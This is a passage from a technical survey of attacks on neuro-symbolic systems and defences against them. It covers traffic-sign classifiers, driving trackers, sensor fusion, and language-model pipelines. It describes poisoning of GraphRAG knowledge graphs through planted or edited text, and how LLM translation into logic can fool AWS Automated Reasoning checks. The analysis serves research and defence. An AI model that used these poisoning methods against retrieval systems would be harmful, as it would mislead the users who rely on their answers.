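The distances in these experiments are artificial. In ordinary addition, changing one digit changes the sum, so the distance is 1 and RNPC could not correct any wrong attributes. Chen and Zhao obtained a distance of 5 by using only ten of the 100,000 possible five-digit combinations, such as 6-3-7-4-6 and 0-9-5-3-1.

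No two of the ten combinations have the same digit in the same position. Anyone who knows the list can identify the whole combination from any one digit, so the five digits are effectively five copies of the same information. RNPC's accuracy of over 80% shows that four correct digits can usually outweigh one false digit, but not that the method protects a sum that depends on every digit.

The traffic signs needed a similar adjustment. In the original dataset, some signs differ in only one of the four attributes, which makes the radius 0. Chen and Zhao selected 29 kinds of sign and merged them into four classes: speed limits, priority road, warnings and directions. A system that reads a limit of 30 as 120 still gets the right class, so the test leaves out some of the most dangerous mistakes a car could make.

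Chen and Zhao suggest increasing the distance between classes by repeating an attribute. If the classes (0, 0) and (0, 1) become (0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1), the distance rises from 1 to 2. But if the same network supplies both copies, an attack that changes one changes the other, so the larger distance gives no extra protection. Their other suggestion, adding new attributes, is more promising if the new attributes depend on different parts of the image, but people would have to label them.

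Another test varied the radius in the formula for five-digit sums without changing the data. Accuracy under attack was highest at the calculated value of 2. Even with a radius of 0, which corrects no errors, RNPC was more robust than the other models. At that setting, it uses only the ten valid combinations out of 100,000. Part of its advantage therefore comes from excluding impossible combinations, as a simple constraint would.

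With a radius of 5, every neighbourhood contains all possible combinations, and accuracy fell to 29.9% with or without an attack. This figure reflects a bias in RNPC's formula, which counts a neighbourhood's probability once for each valid combination in the class. Three of the ten combinations add up to 26, more than for any other sum, so when the image no longer matters, RNPC always answers 26 and is right about three times in ten. The bias could also cause errors at the normal radius. If a class with one valid combination has a neighbourhood probability of 0.6 and the class for 26 has 0.25, their scores are 0.6 and 0.75, and RNPC wrongly answers 26.

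### Attacks that ignored the final answer

Chen and Zhao's attacks tried to make chosen attributes wrong, without targeting particular false values or RNPC's final answer. This makes the test easier for a system that relies on agreement between attributes. In the three-digit data, 6-3-7 is a valid combination with a sum of 16. If an attack turns the first two digits into 8 and 5, they support different combinations, because 8 occurs first only in 8-8-9 and 5 occurs second only in 5-5-1. An attacker who targets the final answer would instead turn them into 9 and 6. Both match 9-6-8, so RNPC would answer 23.

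An earlier defence based on error-correcting codes shows how much the choice of attack can matter. Its developers reported 57% accuracy on small colour photographs at a budget of 0.031. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) attributes this result to the calculations the system used to combine its bits, which made the gradients unreliable. An adaptive attack that removed those calculations, targeted each wrong class in turn and restarted several times reduced the accuracy to less than 5%.

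RNPC may not have the same flaw, but a comparable attack on it would be straightforward. The neighbourhood scores are sums and products of the attribute probabilities, so an attacker can compute their gradients and raise the score of each wrong class in turn. Chen and Zhao did not run this attack, so the accuracy of over 80% applies only to an attacker who targets a single digit and ignores the sum.

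## Traffic signs checked by rules

A stop sign is red and octagonal and has the word "stop" on it. If a classifier labels a sign as a speed limit while other detectors find an octagon and the word "stop", at least one of these outputs must be wrong. RNPC predicted the type of sign from such attributes alone. Other systems keep an ordinary classifier and use knowledge about signs to check or train it.

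### Detectors that vote through rules

Gürel, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*, describe an early system of this kind, called KEMLP. A main classifier names the sign, and smaller detectors each look for one attribute. Two kinds of rule turn their findings into votes:

- A permissive rule infers the sign from an attribute, such as "if it is octagonal, it is a stop sign". The detector votes for "stop sign" if it finds the attribute and otherwise abstains.
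- A preventative rule infers an attribute from the sign, such as "if it is a stop sign, it is red". The detector votes against "stop sign" if the attribute is missing and otherwise abstains.

Let s be 1 if a detector finds its attribute and 0 if it does not, and let w be the weight of its vote. The score for "stop sign" is

S = b + w₀(2s₀ − 1) + Σ wᵢsᵢ − Σ wⱼ(1 − sⱼ)

Here s₀ is the main classifier's prediction, i runs over the permissive detectors, and j runs over the preventative ones. The constant b accounts for how common stop signs are. The system outputs "stop sign" if S is above zero, and the logistic function turns S into a probability.

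In this example, b is 0, the main classifier has a weight of 1, and three attribute detectors each have a weight of 1.5. The octagon and word detectors are permissive, and the colour detector is preventative. The table shows what happens when the camera captures a real stop sign.

| Deceived parts | Score | Probability of "stop sign" |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 + 1.5 + 1.5 − 0 = 4 | 0.98 |
| main classifier | −1 + 1.5 + 1.5 − 0 = 2 | 0.88 |
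| main classifier, octagon | −1 + 0 + 1.5 − 0 = 0.5 | 0.62 |
| main classifier, octagon, word | −1 + 0 + 0 − 0 = −1 | 0.27 |
| main classifier, octagon, colour | −1 + 0 + 1.5 − 1.5 = −1 | 0.27 |

The vote corrects the main classifier when it fails alone or together with one detector. If an attack fools two detectors, the system no longer recognizes the stop sign.

In this example, inserting a stop sign is easier than erasing one. If the main classifier misclassifies a white, rectangular sign as a stop sign, the colour detector votes against and the other two abstain, so the score is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. If the attacker also fools any one detector, the score rises to 1. The attacker must fool two of the four parts to insert a stop sign and three to erase one, because only one of the attribute detectors can vote against a stop sign.

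Gürel and colleagues learned the weights from data. The main classifier is almost perfect on unaltered images, so ordinary training would have given it nearly all the weight. To prevent this, they randomly reversed the main classifier's output in some training examples, but not the other detectors' outputs. The resulting weights are suited to defending against an attacker who deceives only the main classifier.

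They also prove that more detectors make the vote more reliable. Suppose there are two equally common classes, and the main classifier is always right without an attack and always wrong with one. Let n be the number of detectors of each kind, α the chance that a detector votes when its vote would be right, and ε the chance that it votes when its vote would be wrong. The share of correct answers is then at least

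1 − exp(−2n(α − ε)²)

With α = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, this guarantees 62% for one detector of each kind and over 99% for five. The proof assumes that the detectors make independent errors and that α and ε stay the same under attack. A single altered image that fools several detectors violates both assumptions.

### How KEMLP performed

Gürel and colleagues tested the system on 12 types of German traffic sign, with one main classifier and 18 auxiliary networks. Conventional image processing first isolates the sign's border or traces the outline of its contents, and each auxiliary network receives only that part. Changes to the face of a sign may therefore have little effect on a detector that receives the border. For stop signs, however, both the permissive and the preventative rule depend on the octagonal border, and the system has no word detector. It therefore has less independent evidence for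 identifying a stop sign than the system in the example above.

In one test, they digitally added stickers from an earlier attack to images of 40 US stop signs. The main classifier recognised 5% of them, and KEMLP recognised 87.5%. A different defence, which trains the classifier on images partly covered by an adversarial patch, reached 90% without any rules and 100% in combination with them. With a larger training patch, though, that defence reached only 32.5% without the rules, so its success depended on a setting that the defender would have to guess.

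Another test used projected gradient descent. The table gives accuracy at several attack budgets, measured in brightness steps out of 255. The adversarially trained classifier was trained on attacks with a budget of 8.

| Budget | Ordinary classifier | With rules | Adversarially trained | With rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.4% | 98.3% | 93.7% | 96.8% |
| 4 | 67.3% | 85.4% | 84.2% | 92.1% |
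| 8 | 43.1% | 71.8% | 71.8% | 81.6% |
| 16 | 13.5% | 48.9% | 43.2% | 59.2% |
| 32 | 3.6% | 26.1% | 13.0% | 30.6% |

At a perturbation budget of 8, the rules helped as much as adversarial training and reduced accuracy on unaltered signs by less. Using both worked better than using either alone.

These attacks used only the main classifier's gradients. The auxiliary detectors therefore had to cope with changes meant for another network, which is much easier than withstanding an attack on all of them. Gürel and colleagues could not attack the whole pipeline directly because some of its image processing has no usable gradients, so they trained a substitute network to imitate the pipeline's answers and attacked that.

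At a budget of 8, the pipeline with the ordinary classifier got 76.2% right under this attack, compared with 71.8% when the attack targeted only the main classifier. The two tests used different voting weights, so the figures are not exactly comparable. But an attacker with full knowledge of the pipeline could always use the attack against the main classifier, so a strong attack on the whole pipeline should reduce accuracy at least as much. The substitute attack was evidently too weak to show how well the vote resists an attacker who knows the rules and targets every detector.

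The reported accuracies are also somewhat favourable because the researchers chose the share of reversed training outputs separately for different groups of attacks and published the best results. A defender has to choose this share before the attack. With one fixed share, KEMLP still generally outperformed the classifiers without rules.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Statistical Learning with Logical Reasoning* (2020) describes a related system with formal guarantees. The system also relies on the attacker having to fool linked detectors at once. If an attacker makes every detector support the same wrong sign, the rules find no contradiction. Similarly, the rules in the driving backdoor task could not reject a false "forward" when that action was allowed.

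### NeuroShield

Shafiee Sarvestani, Schmidt and Roohi (2026), in *NeuroShield*, use rules during training instead of as votes on a finished prediction. One network turns the image into 512 numbers. From these, a classifier predicts one of 43 sign types, and small additional networks predict attributes such as shape, colour and icon. A penalty applies when the network is more confident in the sign than in the attributes that the sign should have:

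penalty = −log min(1, Π pⱼ^wⱼ / p_c)

Here p_c is the confidence in the sign type, pⱼ the confidence in each expected attribute and wⱼ that attribute's weight. Suppose the network gives "stop sign" a confidence of 0.9, "red" 0.8 and "octagonal" 0.5. With weights of 1, the ratio is (0.8 × 0.5) / 0.9 = 0.44 and the penalty is 0.81. If both attributes had a confidence of 0.95, their product would be just above 0.9 and the penalty would be zero. The weights increase for attributes that the network often gets wrong.

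A second penalty encourages the network to spread its confidence over all signs with the same attributes, such as all speed limits. This makes its mistakes easier to understand, but it does nothing to stop an attacker from making the network read a limit of 30 as 120.

The researchers tested the network with the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent, each with a budget of 8/255. "Mixed" training in the table uses both altered and unaltered images.

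| Training | No attack | Fast gradient sign | Projected gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.7% | 36.7% | 25.5% |
| Rules only | 97.9% | 38.3% | 19.9% |
| Mixed, fast gradient sign | 96.4% | 46.7% | 34.1% |
| The same with rules | 98.2% | 63.1% | 42.7% |
| Mixed, projected gradient descent | 7.0% | 44.3% | 39.7% |
| The same with rules | 98.5% | 65.8% | 56.0% |

Rules without adversarial training made the network more vulnerable to projected gradient descent. Rules combined with adversarial training seem to help a great deal, but the comparison behind the headline result is doubtful. Shafiee Sarvestani and colleagues report that rules raised accuracy under this attack from 38.65% to 56%. The network that scored 38.65% had trained only on altered images and recognised 4.5% of unaltered signs. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so a network's accuracy under the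 strongest attack can't exceed its accuracy on unaltered images. Either the attack was helping the network or something went wrong in training or testing. The mixed version has the same problem.

The networks trained with the fast gradient sign method allow a fairer comparison. For these networks, the rules added 16.4 points against that method and 8.6 points against projected gradient descent, which suggests a real but smaller benefit.

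The study describes no attack on the attribute predictions or the rules. Such an attack would be simple to set up, because all the predictions come from the same 512 numbers and the whole network is differentiable. The attacker could add up the errors for the sign and its attributes and use the total to push all the predictions towards another sign. In the RNPC traffic sign tests, attacks on one attribute damaged the predictions of others even though each attribute had its own network. An attacker who only wants a wrong sign type does not need to change the attribute predictions, unless the car compares them with the sign type before it acts.

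### Why a missed sign may not become a missed stop

The accuracies so far are for single images, but a car films a sign many times as it approaches. A tracker links the detections from successive frames. It typically starts to follow an object after H detections in a row and drops it after R misses in a row. Baidu's Apollo driving software uses H = 4 and R = 6.

If an attack hides the sign in 10% of frames and the misses are independent, the chance that the detector misses it in all of six given frames is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. If the attack hides the sign in 98% of frames, the chance is 0.98⁶ = 0.89. Over 40 frames (R = 40, a value from another tracker), it falls to 0.45. A hiding attack that works in most frames may therefore have no effect on the car.

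Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested printed stop signs from existing attacks. They filmed the signs from 45 down to 4 metres and measured how often object detectors found them at each distance. They then dropped detections at the same rates in a driving simulator with a tracker, a planner and a controller. The five combinations of attack and detector had average success rates from 5.2% to 71.2% per frame, but none made the car run the stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 miles per hour in cases where it stopped properly without an attack.

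At 30 miles per hour, the car needs about 15 metres to stop. Under one attack, the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames taken 15 to 20 metres away from it, so the tracker was tracking the sign in time for the car to brake.

The highest success rate, 71.2%, also overstates what that attack did to the detector, because it is an average over all distances, including those beyond 25 metres, where this detector never found an unaltered stop sign. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector found the attacked sign slightly more often than the unaltered one. The attack reduced detection only within 10 metres, which was too late to affect braking at these speeds.

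Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to focus on the distances that matter for braking. Across six combinations of detector and speed, the share of runs in which the car passed the stop line rose from 0% to an average of 72%. The rate was 100% for three combinations but only 10% for one at 25 miles per hour, where the car could brake later. The earlier attacks had therefore failed largely because their designers ignored the rest of the vehicle.

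Braking strength also made a difference. A car travelling at 35 miles per hour needs about 20 metres to stop when braking at 6 metres per second squared, but 36 metres at 3.4. One of the original attacks hid the sign almost completely beyond 30 metres and only rarely between 20 and 25. Under this attack, the car always stopped in time with the harder braking, but with the gentler braking it ran the sign in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with those of Autoware, another driving system.

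Trackers protected pedestrians less well. An existing attack that uses a printed T-shirt to hide its wearer caused collisions in 47% of simulated runs, and the redesigned version in 82%. The simulator may also have overstated the tracker's reliability, because it dropped detections independently in each frame. In real video, neighbouring frames are similar, so a detector probably misses a pedestrian for more frames in a row, which would help an attacker.

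### Cars that remember signs

Commercial cars may keep a sign in memory much longer than a tracker does. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) displayed a sign to four car models for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and drove past the spot. Three models still treated the sign as present and cleared it only after passing its position.

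This memory is a simple symbolic rule, under which a sign exists until the car has passed it. The rule repairs later misses, but it also preserves a false detection. To estimate the effect, divide the approach into m periods, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and let x be the attack's success rate in each one. If the periods are independent, the chances of success are

hiding a sign: xᵐ

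inserting a sign: 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

A hiding attack must succeed in every period, while an inserting attack needs to succeed only once. With x = 0.5 and m = 5, the chance of success is 3% for hiding and 97% for inserting. Wang and colleagues applied a more detailed version of these formulas to measurements of existing hiding attacks in which the attacker had full knowledge of the detector. The success rates fell from 56.8% to 6.6%, from 87.1% to 45.1% and from 47.5% to 5.2%.

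They also tried these three attacks on the four cars, using altered stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. They did not know the cars' internal models, so they designed the attacks against two public detectors and relied on them transferring to the cars. Of 30 combinations of attack, public detector, car and sign, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two succeeded in every run, and both were against the same car's stop sign recognition. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer between models in the original studies.

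Memory cannot explain all of these failures. The one car without it resisted every attack, and the car that failed to recognise the altered stop signs had it. Poor transfer to an unknown model is probably another cause.

The tests also took place at 5 miles per hour in a car park, which gave the car more chances to detect each sign. If a sign is visible for 30 metres and the car takes a second to memorise it, the car has about 13 such periods at that speed but only about two at 30 miles per hour. An attack with x = 0.9 would then hide the sign 24% of the time in the car park and 79% of the time on the road. The low success rate may therefore not hold at normal speeds.

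Attacks that make cars report false signs have been more successful than attacks that hide signs. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently misled one commercial system on the road. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), two commercial cars displayed a false speed limit or warning sign in 97% of runs. These results fit the formula for inserting a sign, although the attacks and cars differed from those in the hiding tests.

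The hiding tests and the 2025 test counted what appeared on the car's display, but not whether the car or its driver then braked, sped up or ignored the sign. The simulations by Wang, Luo and colleagues measured a wrong action, but used detection rates from public models instead of a commercial system. Neither kind of test shows how often deceiving a commercial car's recogniser leads to a dangerous manoeuvre.

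### Checking one sensor against another

Memory and tracking compare a camera's output with its earlier output. A car with several sensors can also compare their outputs from the same moment. Many cars combine a camera with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Ordinary sensor fusion projects each object the lidar detects onto the camera image and checks whether it overlaps with an object there.

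The fusion check can miss false distances because a camera image contains little direct information about them. Hallyburton and Pajic (2025), in *Assured Autonomy with Neuro-Symbolic Perception*, show that an attacker who can falsify lidar detections can shift a car's detected position more than 40 metres along the camera's line of sight while the two outlines still overlap by more than 90%. The check accepts the false position, which could lead the planner to brake unnecessarily or to drive into a vehicle that it places much further away.

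They also propose comparing relations between objects. A scene graph lists the objects in a scene and links them by relations such as "in front of" or "next to". A vision-language model builds one graph from the camera image, and geometric rules build another from the lidar data. Suppose the camera shows a van in front of a truck, and an attack moves the van behind the truck in the lidar data. The overlap check still passes, but the two graphs no longer match.

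In a simulated scene with a car, a van, a bicycle and a truck, the comparison exposed a van that the attacker had moved. Hallyburton and Pajic present this as a feasibility study and give no detection or false alarm rates. Those rates matter because the camera graph comes from a neural network that can misjudge relations even without an attack. Hallyburton and Pajic acknowledge that noisy or incomplete graphs can lead to wrong conclusions. The vision-language model also needs a lot of computation, so they suggest training smaller, specialised models for use in a moving car.

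The attack in the study moves an object as far as possible while keeping the overlap high, but it does not try to preserve the relations in the graph. An attacker who knew about the check could add that condition and move the van only as far as its order relative to the truck allows. If the van were alone on the road, it would have no relations to other objects that could change, although the graph could still contain its position relative to the car. An attacker who could also alter the camera image could try to make both graphs agree on the false scene.

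## Language models that turn text into logic and graph facts

Language models can turn text into structures similar to the scene graphs in the previous section, which came from camera images and laser measurements. They serve as the concept extractor in two common kinds of system. The first kind translates sentences into logical formulas and passes them to a solver, a program that works out what follows from them. The second reads a collection of documents and writes down facts as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Stuxnet – uses – DLL injection". These facts form a knowledge graph, which a program searches to answer questions.

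False symbols are most useful to an attacker when they are well formed. A solver rejects a formula with a missing bracket, but it accepts one that gives a period as 18 months when the text means 8 months.

### A valid proof from a false formula

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a service that checks chatbot answers against a company's rules. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, part of the documentation, uses a rule about parental leave:

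(full-time and months of employment > 12) → eligible for parental leave

A full-time employee writes that they have been at the company for 18 months, and the chatbot replies that they are eligible. A language model translates this into "full-time = true", "months of employment = 18" and the claim "eligible = true". Since 18 is more than 12, the solver proves the claim.

Suppose the employee instead writes "I've been here for 18 months, the first ten as a contractor". The company counts only months of continuous employment, so the correct value is 8. If the model still outputs 18, the solver receives the same formulas as before and returns the same proof. The proof is valid, but the employee's message does not support its conclusion. With the correct value, the solver could not prove the claim. It could not refute the claim either, because the rule does not exclude other routes to eligibility.

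A bad translation can also make a proof trivial. *FaithformBench* (2026) gives examples of a language model formalising mathematical steps that researchers had altered to make them false. In one, the model added premises that contradicted each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the proof checker accepted the false step. In another, the researchers had changed the length of a line from 13 to 12 units. The model left out the points and the distance formula, and proved only that a number equals itself.

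### Small changes of meaning without an attacker

Bansal, Kurniawan and Frermann (2025), in *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems*, tested whether a solver makes language models less sensitive to wording. They used two versions of 81 problems, the second of which replaced key nouns with implausible ones but kept the same logical answer. They did not search for wording that would fool the models, so this was not a test against an attacker.

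In the solver-backed system, LINC, a language model translates the premises and a conclusion into logic. A theorem prover then decides whether the conclusion is true, false or uncertain. LINC repeats this ten times and takes the most common answer. The table gives accuracy on the original problems, then on the altered ones.

| Language model | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning | LINC |
|---|---|---|---|
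| Mistral 7B | 85% / 44% | 88% / 62% | 60% / 57% |
| Qwen 7B | 84% / 65% | 88% / 86% | 67% / 67% |
| Qwen 32B | 93% / 81% | 89% / 90% | 70% / 74% |
| Gemma 12B | 90% / 73% | 93% / 90% | 69% / 67% |
| Llama 8B | 86% / 48% | 93% / 73% | 60% / 56% |

LINC's score never changed by more than four problems between the two versions, but LINC was less accurate than step-by-step reasoning on both versions with every model. With only 81 problems, the test could miss a real drop of a few points.

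Some of LINC's errors came from missing connections between predicates. If the model writes "Dog" in one formula and "CuteDog" in another, the prover has no rule that a cute dog is a dog, so it returns "uncertain". This is safer than wrongly returning "true", unless a later program treats everything unproved as false.

In *Investigating the Robustness of Deductive Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Hoppe, Ilievski and Kalo (2025) negated a premise, usually with a single "not", which reversed the correct answer. In separate tests, they put randomly chosen irrelevant sentences before the premises.

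The irrelevant sentences led to more formulas that the prover could not parse, and the system guessed in those cases. The negations did not lead to more of these failures, but the accuracy of GPT-4o-mini with a prover still fell from 84% to 64%. The model was evidently writing formulas that the prover could parse but that had the wrong meaning. Part of the drop may come from the choice of problems, because the answer was "no" for about two thirds of the original problems and half of the altered ones. Models that reasoned without a prover also lost accuracy on the negated premises.

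Hoppe and colleagues then sent the prover's error messages back to the models. This reduced syntax errors but did not consistently improve accuracy, probably because many of the repaired formulas still had the wrong meaning. A prover reports no error when a formula is well formed but has the wrong meaning, for example because it omits "not".

### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

A company using the AWS service uploads a document such as a staff handbook. Language models turn it into rules and a list of variables, which staff can review. When a chatbot answers a question, several models independently translate the question and answer into logic. A solver compares the translations, then checks the answer against the rules.

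*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes the comparison, which gives each reading a confidence score equal to the share of translations that support it. If two of three models translate the contractor's message as 18 months and the third as 8, the scores are 2/3 and 1/3. By default all three must agree, so the service reports the translation as ambiguous and returns the competing readings with a scenario in which they lead to different results. AWS recommends that the application ask the user to clarify and then check the answer again.

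AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* lists "No prompt injection protection" as the first limitation. The service checks manipulated text as written, and AWS recommends separate filters to detect such attacks. If someone falsely claims 18 months of employment, all the models can translate the claim correctly and agree on the translation.

The models can also agree because they all leave something out. AWS gives the example of a student who says they may submit homework late because they have a fake doctor's note. If the rules have no variable for whether a note is genuine, the service may declare the statement valid. It will probably list "fake doctor's note" as untranslated, but it does not block answers, so the application has to act on the warning.

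AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that answers follow the company's rules. The guarantee covers the solver's step and depends on the text being translated correctly into logic.

An and colleagues measured the benefit of repeated translation on 563 answers about policy documents. They checked each answer three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions, using automatically extracted rules that nobody had corrected.

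| Result | One translation | Three translations that must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Correct approvals | 317 | 169 |
| False approvals | 27 | 10 |
| False share of all approvals | 7.8% | 5.6% |
| Share of valid answers approved | 28.0% | 14.9% |

The agreement rule removed 63% of the false approvals but also 47% of the correct ones, so approvals became only slightly more trustworthy. About one approval in 18 was false. The headline "soundness" figure of 99.4% is based on the ten false approvals as a share of all 1,689 decisions, but two thirds of those decisions concerned valid answers, which the service could not falsely approve.

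If the models made independent errors, three of them would almost never agree on the same false approval. One reason they might agree is that they all use the same extracted rules. When a rule is wrong, all three can translate the answer perfectly and still reach the same wrong result. In a smaller test on an airline's refund policy, false approvals fell from two to none after people corrected the rules, and the share of valid answers approved rose from 25% to 45.5%. The test had only 62 cases, and the researchers had used some of them while correcting the rules.

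Neither test included an attacker. Someone who can query the service could try different phrasings until all the models make the same mistake, so the measured error rates are weak evidence of how often deliberate attacks would succeed.

### One false relation in many answers

Retrieval-augmented generation gives a language model relevant passages before it answers a question. In a version called GraphRAG, a language model first extracts entities and relations from each passage, and the system merges them into one graph. The system also groups closely connected entities and summarises each group. For each question, it retrieves the relevant parts of the graph, the summaries and the original passages, and a language model uses them to write the answer.

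Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GraphRAG under Fire*, illustrate an attack with the malware Stuxnet. The graph contains two facts:

- Stuxnet – uses – DLL injection
- DLL injection – mitigated by – behaviour prevention on endpoint

The system can answer "How can I mitigate Stuxnet?" by following two relations, from Stuxnet to the technique it uses and from that technique to its countermeasures. An attacker adds a text claiming that an updated Stuxnet uses process hollowing instead of DLL injection. The model extracts the triple "Stuxnet – uses – process hollowing", which is well formed and matches the text but is false. The system then recommends countermeasures for the wrong technique.

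A logic program that searched this graph would make the same mistake, even though its proof would be valid. It might use the rule that whatever mitigates a technique also mitigates any malware that uses that technique. The rule is sound, but the program would be applying it to a false fact. The question "How can I detect Stuxnet?" relies on the same relation, so its answer is also wrong, much as one misread shape changed several conclusions about rolling and stacking.

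The attacker in this study can add text but cannot see the existing documents or the graph. The attacker uses a language model to guess which relations the target questions depend on, then repeatedly picks the relation shared by the most questions not yet covered. For each relation, the attacker adds three versions of a false claim and texts that link it to five supporting entities. The supporting texts matter because GraphRAG favours well-connected entities. Using three supporting relations instead of none raised the success rate by 40 to 60 percentage points.

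The table compares this attack with PoisonedRAG, an older attack that plants a separate false answer for each question.

| Questions | PoisonedRAG, ordinary retrieval | PoisonedRAG, GraphRAG | New attack, any wrong answer | New attack, chosen answer | Questions per false relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 88.4% | 57.6% | 89.2% | 89.2% | 3.4 |
| Geography | 71.6% | 59.3% | 76.1% | 74.5% | 3.4 |
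| Medicine | 69.5% | 58.9% | 75.8% | 73.8% | 3.2 |
| Cybersecurity | 97.4% | 68.4% | 96.4% | 95.0% | 2.3 |

The graph gave some protection against the older attack because the extracting model sometimes dropped the false statement or attached it to an entity with too few connections for the system to retrieve. The new attack overcame this protection. *KEPo* (2026) also reports that older attacks leave isolated fragments in the graph. Its attack avoids this by presenting false facts as later developments of true ones. In the Stuxnet study, leaving out the claim that the change was recent lowered the attack's success rate by an average of 18.3 points.

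The results for a chosen answer are stronger evidence than those in the "any wrong answer" column, which counts mistakes the system would have made anyway as successes. The system would rarely produce the attacker's chosen answer by accident.

The untargeted attack needed 105 to 133 tokens (words or parts of words) per question, 16% to 32% fewer than PoisonedRAG. Each set had about 300 questions, so the attacker had to add about 30,000 to 40,000 tokens in total.

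### Edits to a few existing words

An attacker who can edit a trusted document needs far less text. In *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs*, Wen, Chen and colleagues (2025) changed passages in a book and in Wikipedia articles without adding documents. Their targeted attack finds the part of the graph that most influences the answer to a question, then has a language model rewrite the passages that part was built from.

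| Document | Total words | Words changed: average (minimum) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Little Prince* | 94,496 | 155 (48) | 93.1% |
| Financial crisis of 2007–2008 | 40,223 | 325 (76) | 89.5% |
| Japanese asset price bubble | 44,445 | 334 (113) | 91.2% |

The 48 words cited with the 93.1% in the study's introduction are the minimum, and the average is about three times as high. Still, the attacker changed less than 1% of each document. Rewriting a single passage succeeded 55.8% of the time, and rewriting three succeeded 91.2% of the time.

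Wen and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot see the graph, yet the attack uses the graph's connections to choose the passages. An attacker could use a language model to build a copy of the graph from the same public text, but the copy might contain somewhat different relations.

A second attack, an erasure attack on relations, lowers accuracy on all questions by breaking the links between mentions of the same thing. Suppose an article says "The bank failed in 2008. It had lent heavily to builders." If an attacker changes "It" to "The institution", a person would still understand the sentence, but the model may create a separate entity for the institution, so that the graph no longer connects the bank to the loans.

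Changing 60 of the 134,072 words in an article on the Russo-Ukrainian War distorted the graph enough to lower accuracy on questions from 95% to 50% with Microsoft's GraphRAG and from 90% to 45% with LightRAG, a lighter system. An attack that replaced words with synonyms without regard to these links lowered accuracy only to 85% on both systems. The researchers wrote only 20 to 30 questions per document, so the 45-point drop amounts to roughly 9 to 14 answers.

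Existing detectors found very few of the altered passages, and the best had an F1 score of 0.13 (1 is perfect). One detector compared the altered text with the original. A defender who has the original can list every changed word, but someone must still decide which edits are malicious.

*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) concludes from the newer studies that the graph is a second attack surface rather than a second line of defence. It also notes that each study used its own test and definition of success. The 93.1% for edited words and the 96.4% for added text therefore cannot show which attack is stronger.

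### Agreement checks and links to the source

Another way to check a formula is to translate it back into English. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett translate a legal rule into logic, back into English and into logic again. A solver then tests whether the two formulas are equivalent. By a separate measure, rules from two Texas legal codes that failed this test changed in meaning 1.4 to 2.5 times as much as rules that passed.

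A failed test is therefore a useful warning, but a test can pass even when the first translation is wrong. If the model turns the contractor's message into "employed for 18 months", the English version and the second formula will also contain 18 months, so the two formulas will agree despite the mistake. *claimcheck* (2026) describes an evaluation in which one such check accepted all 60 correct statements but rejected only 40% to 70% of each type of incorrect one.

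*FOL-Proof* (2026) checks formulas without using another language model. It derives a sentence's possible meanings with fixed grammatical rules, certifies a formula only if it is equivalent to one of them, and abstains when the check is inconclusive. This removes the risk that two models make the same mistake, but it does not resolve ambiguity. "All employees are not eligible" can mean that none are or that some are not, and a certificate for either formula would not show which one the writer meant.

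Repetition helps even less once a false fact is in a graph. When Liang and colleagues reworded the questions, their attack's success rate fell by at most 2.9 points, because every version retrieved the same false relation. Comparing the reasoning in three answers to the same question stopped about 10% of attacks on geography and medicine and was ineffective on cybersecurity.

Labelling the sources worked better. Liang and colleagues added a trust score to each passage, 5 out of 5 for clean sources and 3 out of 5 for questionable ones, and the attack's success rate on general knowledge fell from 89.2% to 45.7%. But the experiment assumed that the defender knew which sources were questionable. A trusted Wikipedia article would keep its high score even if an attacker changed a few words.

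Links from each symbol to its source make errors easier to find. AWS announced in *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (2026) that it had added them to its extracted rules. A reviewer can click on a rule and read the statement behind it, which would expose a rule that the model had invented or misread. A similar link from "18 months" to the contractor's message would expose that error too. However, a link cannot expose a forgery in the source itself, such as a false diagnosis written into a hospital letter. To detect one, the reviewer needs an earlier version of the document or an independent source.

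## Adversarial training and feature squeezing

Adversarial training, which means training a network on attacked images, is the most widely studied defence against adversarial examples. Robust Concept Learning and the attribute recognisers of RNPC both relied on it. Feature squeezing leaves the network unchanged and simplifies the image, for example by reducing the number of shades. Researchers developed both methods mainly for classifiers that give one answer per image. A concept extractor may have 20 or 100 outputs, and a symbolic engine may draw a conclusion from any of them, so results for ordinary classifiers apply only partly to concept extractors.

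### Training against the worst change

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. Mądry and colleagues look for weights that keep the average loss small even after the worst change within the budget:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E is the average over images x with labels y, and δ is any change within the budget. The inner maximum describes an attacker who raises the loss while the weights stay fixed. The outer minimum describes the training, which lowers the loss that the attacker has reached. An extractor has a label cⱼ for every concept, so its loss is a sum over the concepts:

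min over θ of E[ max over δ of Σⱼ Lⱼ(θ, x + δ, cⱼ) ]

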